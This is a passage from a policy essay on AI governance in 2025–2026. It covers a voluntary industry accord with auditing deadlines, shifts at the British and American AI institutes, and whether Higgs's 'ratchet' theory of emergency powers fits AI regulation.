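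According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), Trump still takes advice on AI from David Sacks and from Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia and signed the accord. Both have business reasons to prefer light rules. If access to the president is a measure of influence, people who play down the danger have gained at least as much influence as people who warn about it.

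The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor, and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but not whether the auditor will see anything important or what will happen if it finds a fault.

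So far, the companies have gained an early say in the standards and given up little beyond what they had already promised. Auditors have gained six very rich potential customers, and the government has gained some information and a new committee.

### Whether a ratchet is visible

Governments have more authority over AI than they did in 2022, when neither Britain nor the United States had an AI institute, but some of that authority has also shrunk. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from questions such as bias to crime and national security. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its July action plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its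 guide to managing AI risk, but also supported a larger industry of AI evaluators, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. In 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Authority began to grow again in June 2026, when Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their release, apparently because of their hacking abilities. The accord and the task force followed the attack on Hugging Face. This pattern of growth after an alarm, partial retreat and further growth looks like Higgs's ratchet. Both institutes outlived the governments that founded them, partly by changing their purpose, much as the civil-defence agencies of the 1960s turned to dealing with floods and fires.

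But YouGov's polls don't show that fear had faded before the retreat of 2025. The more obvious cause was a new administration with different views. Higgs's theory concerns powers that outlast an emergency, and people who fear AI don't believe the emergency has ended.

Most of the new arrangements also lack the power to compel, which concerned Higgs most. The British institute, the American pre-release tests and the accord all depend on the companies' consent. Laws such as SB 53 and the AI Act do compel companies, but they are too new to show whether legislators will keep them once they are no longer needed. Weak public demand doesn't seem to explain this restraint. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites polls in which 89 percent of British people wanted an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and 80 percent of Americans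 wanted rules on AI safety even if they slowed development.

Congress could change this by creating the power Amodei proposed on 30 November to halt AI development. An official who could stop a company worth more than $1 trillion would have far more influence than any AI institute has today. Congress could make that power expire unless it voted to renew it, as it did with the terrorism insurance programme, which it has extended every time.
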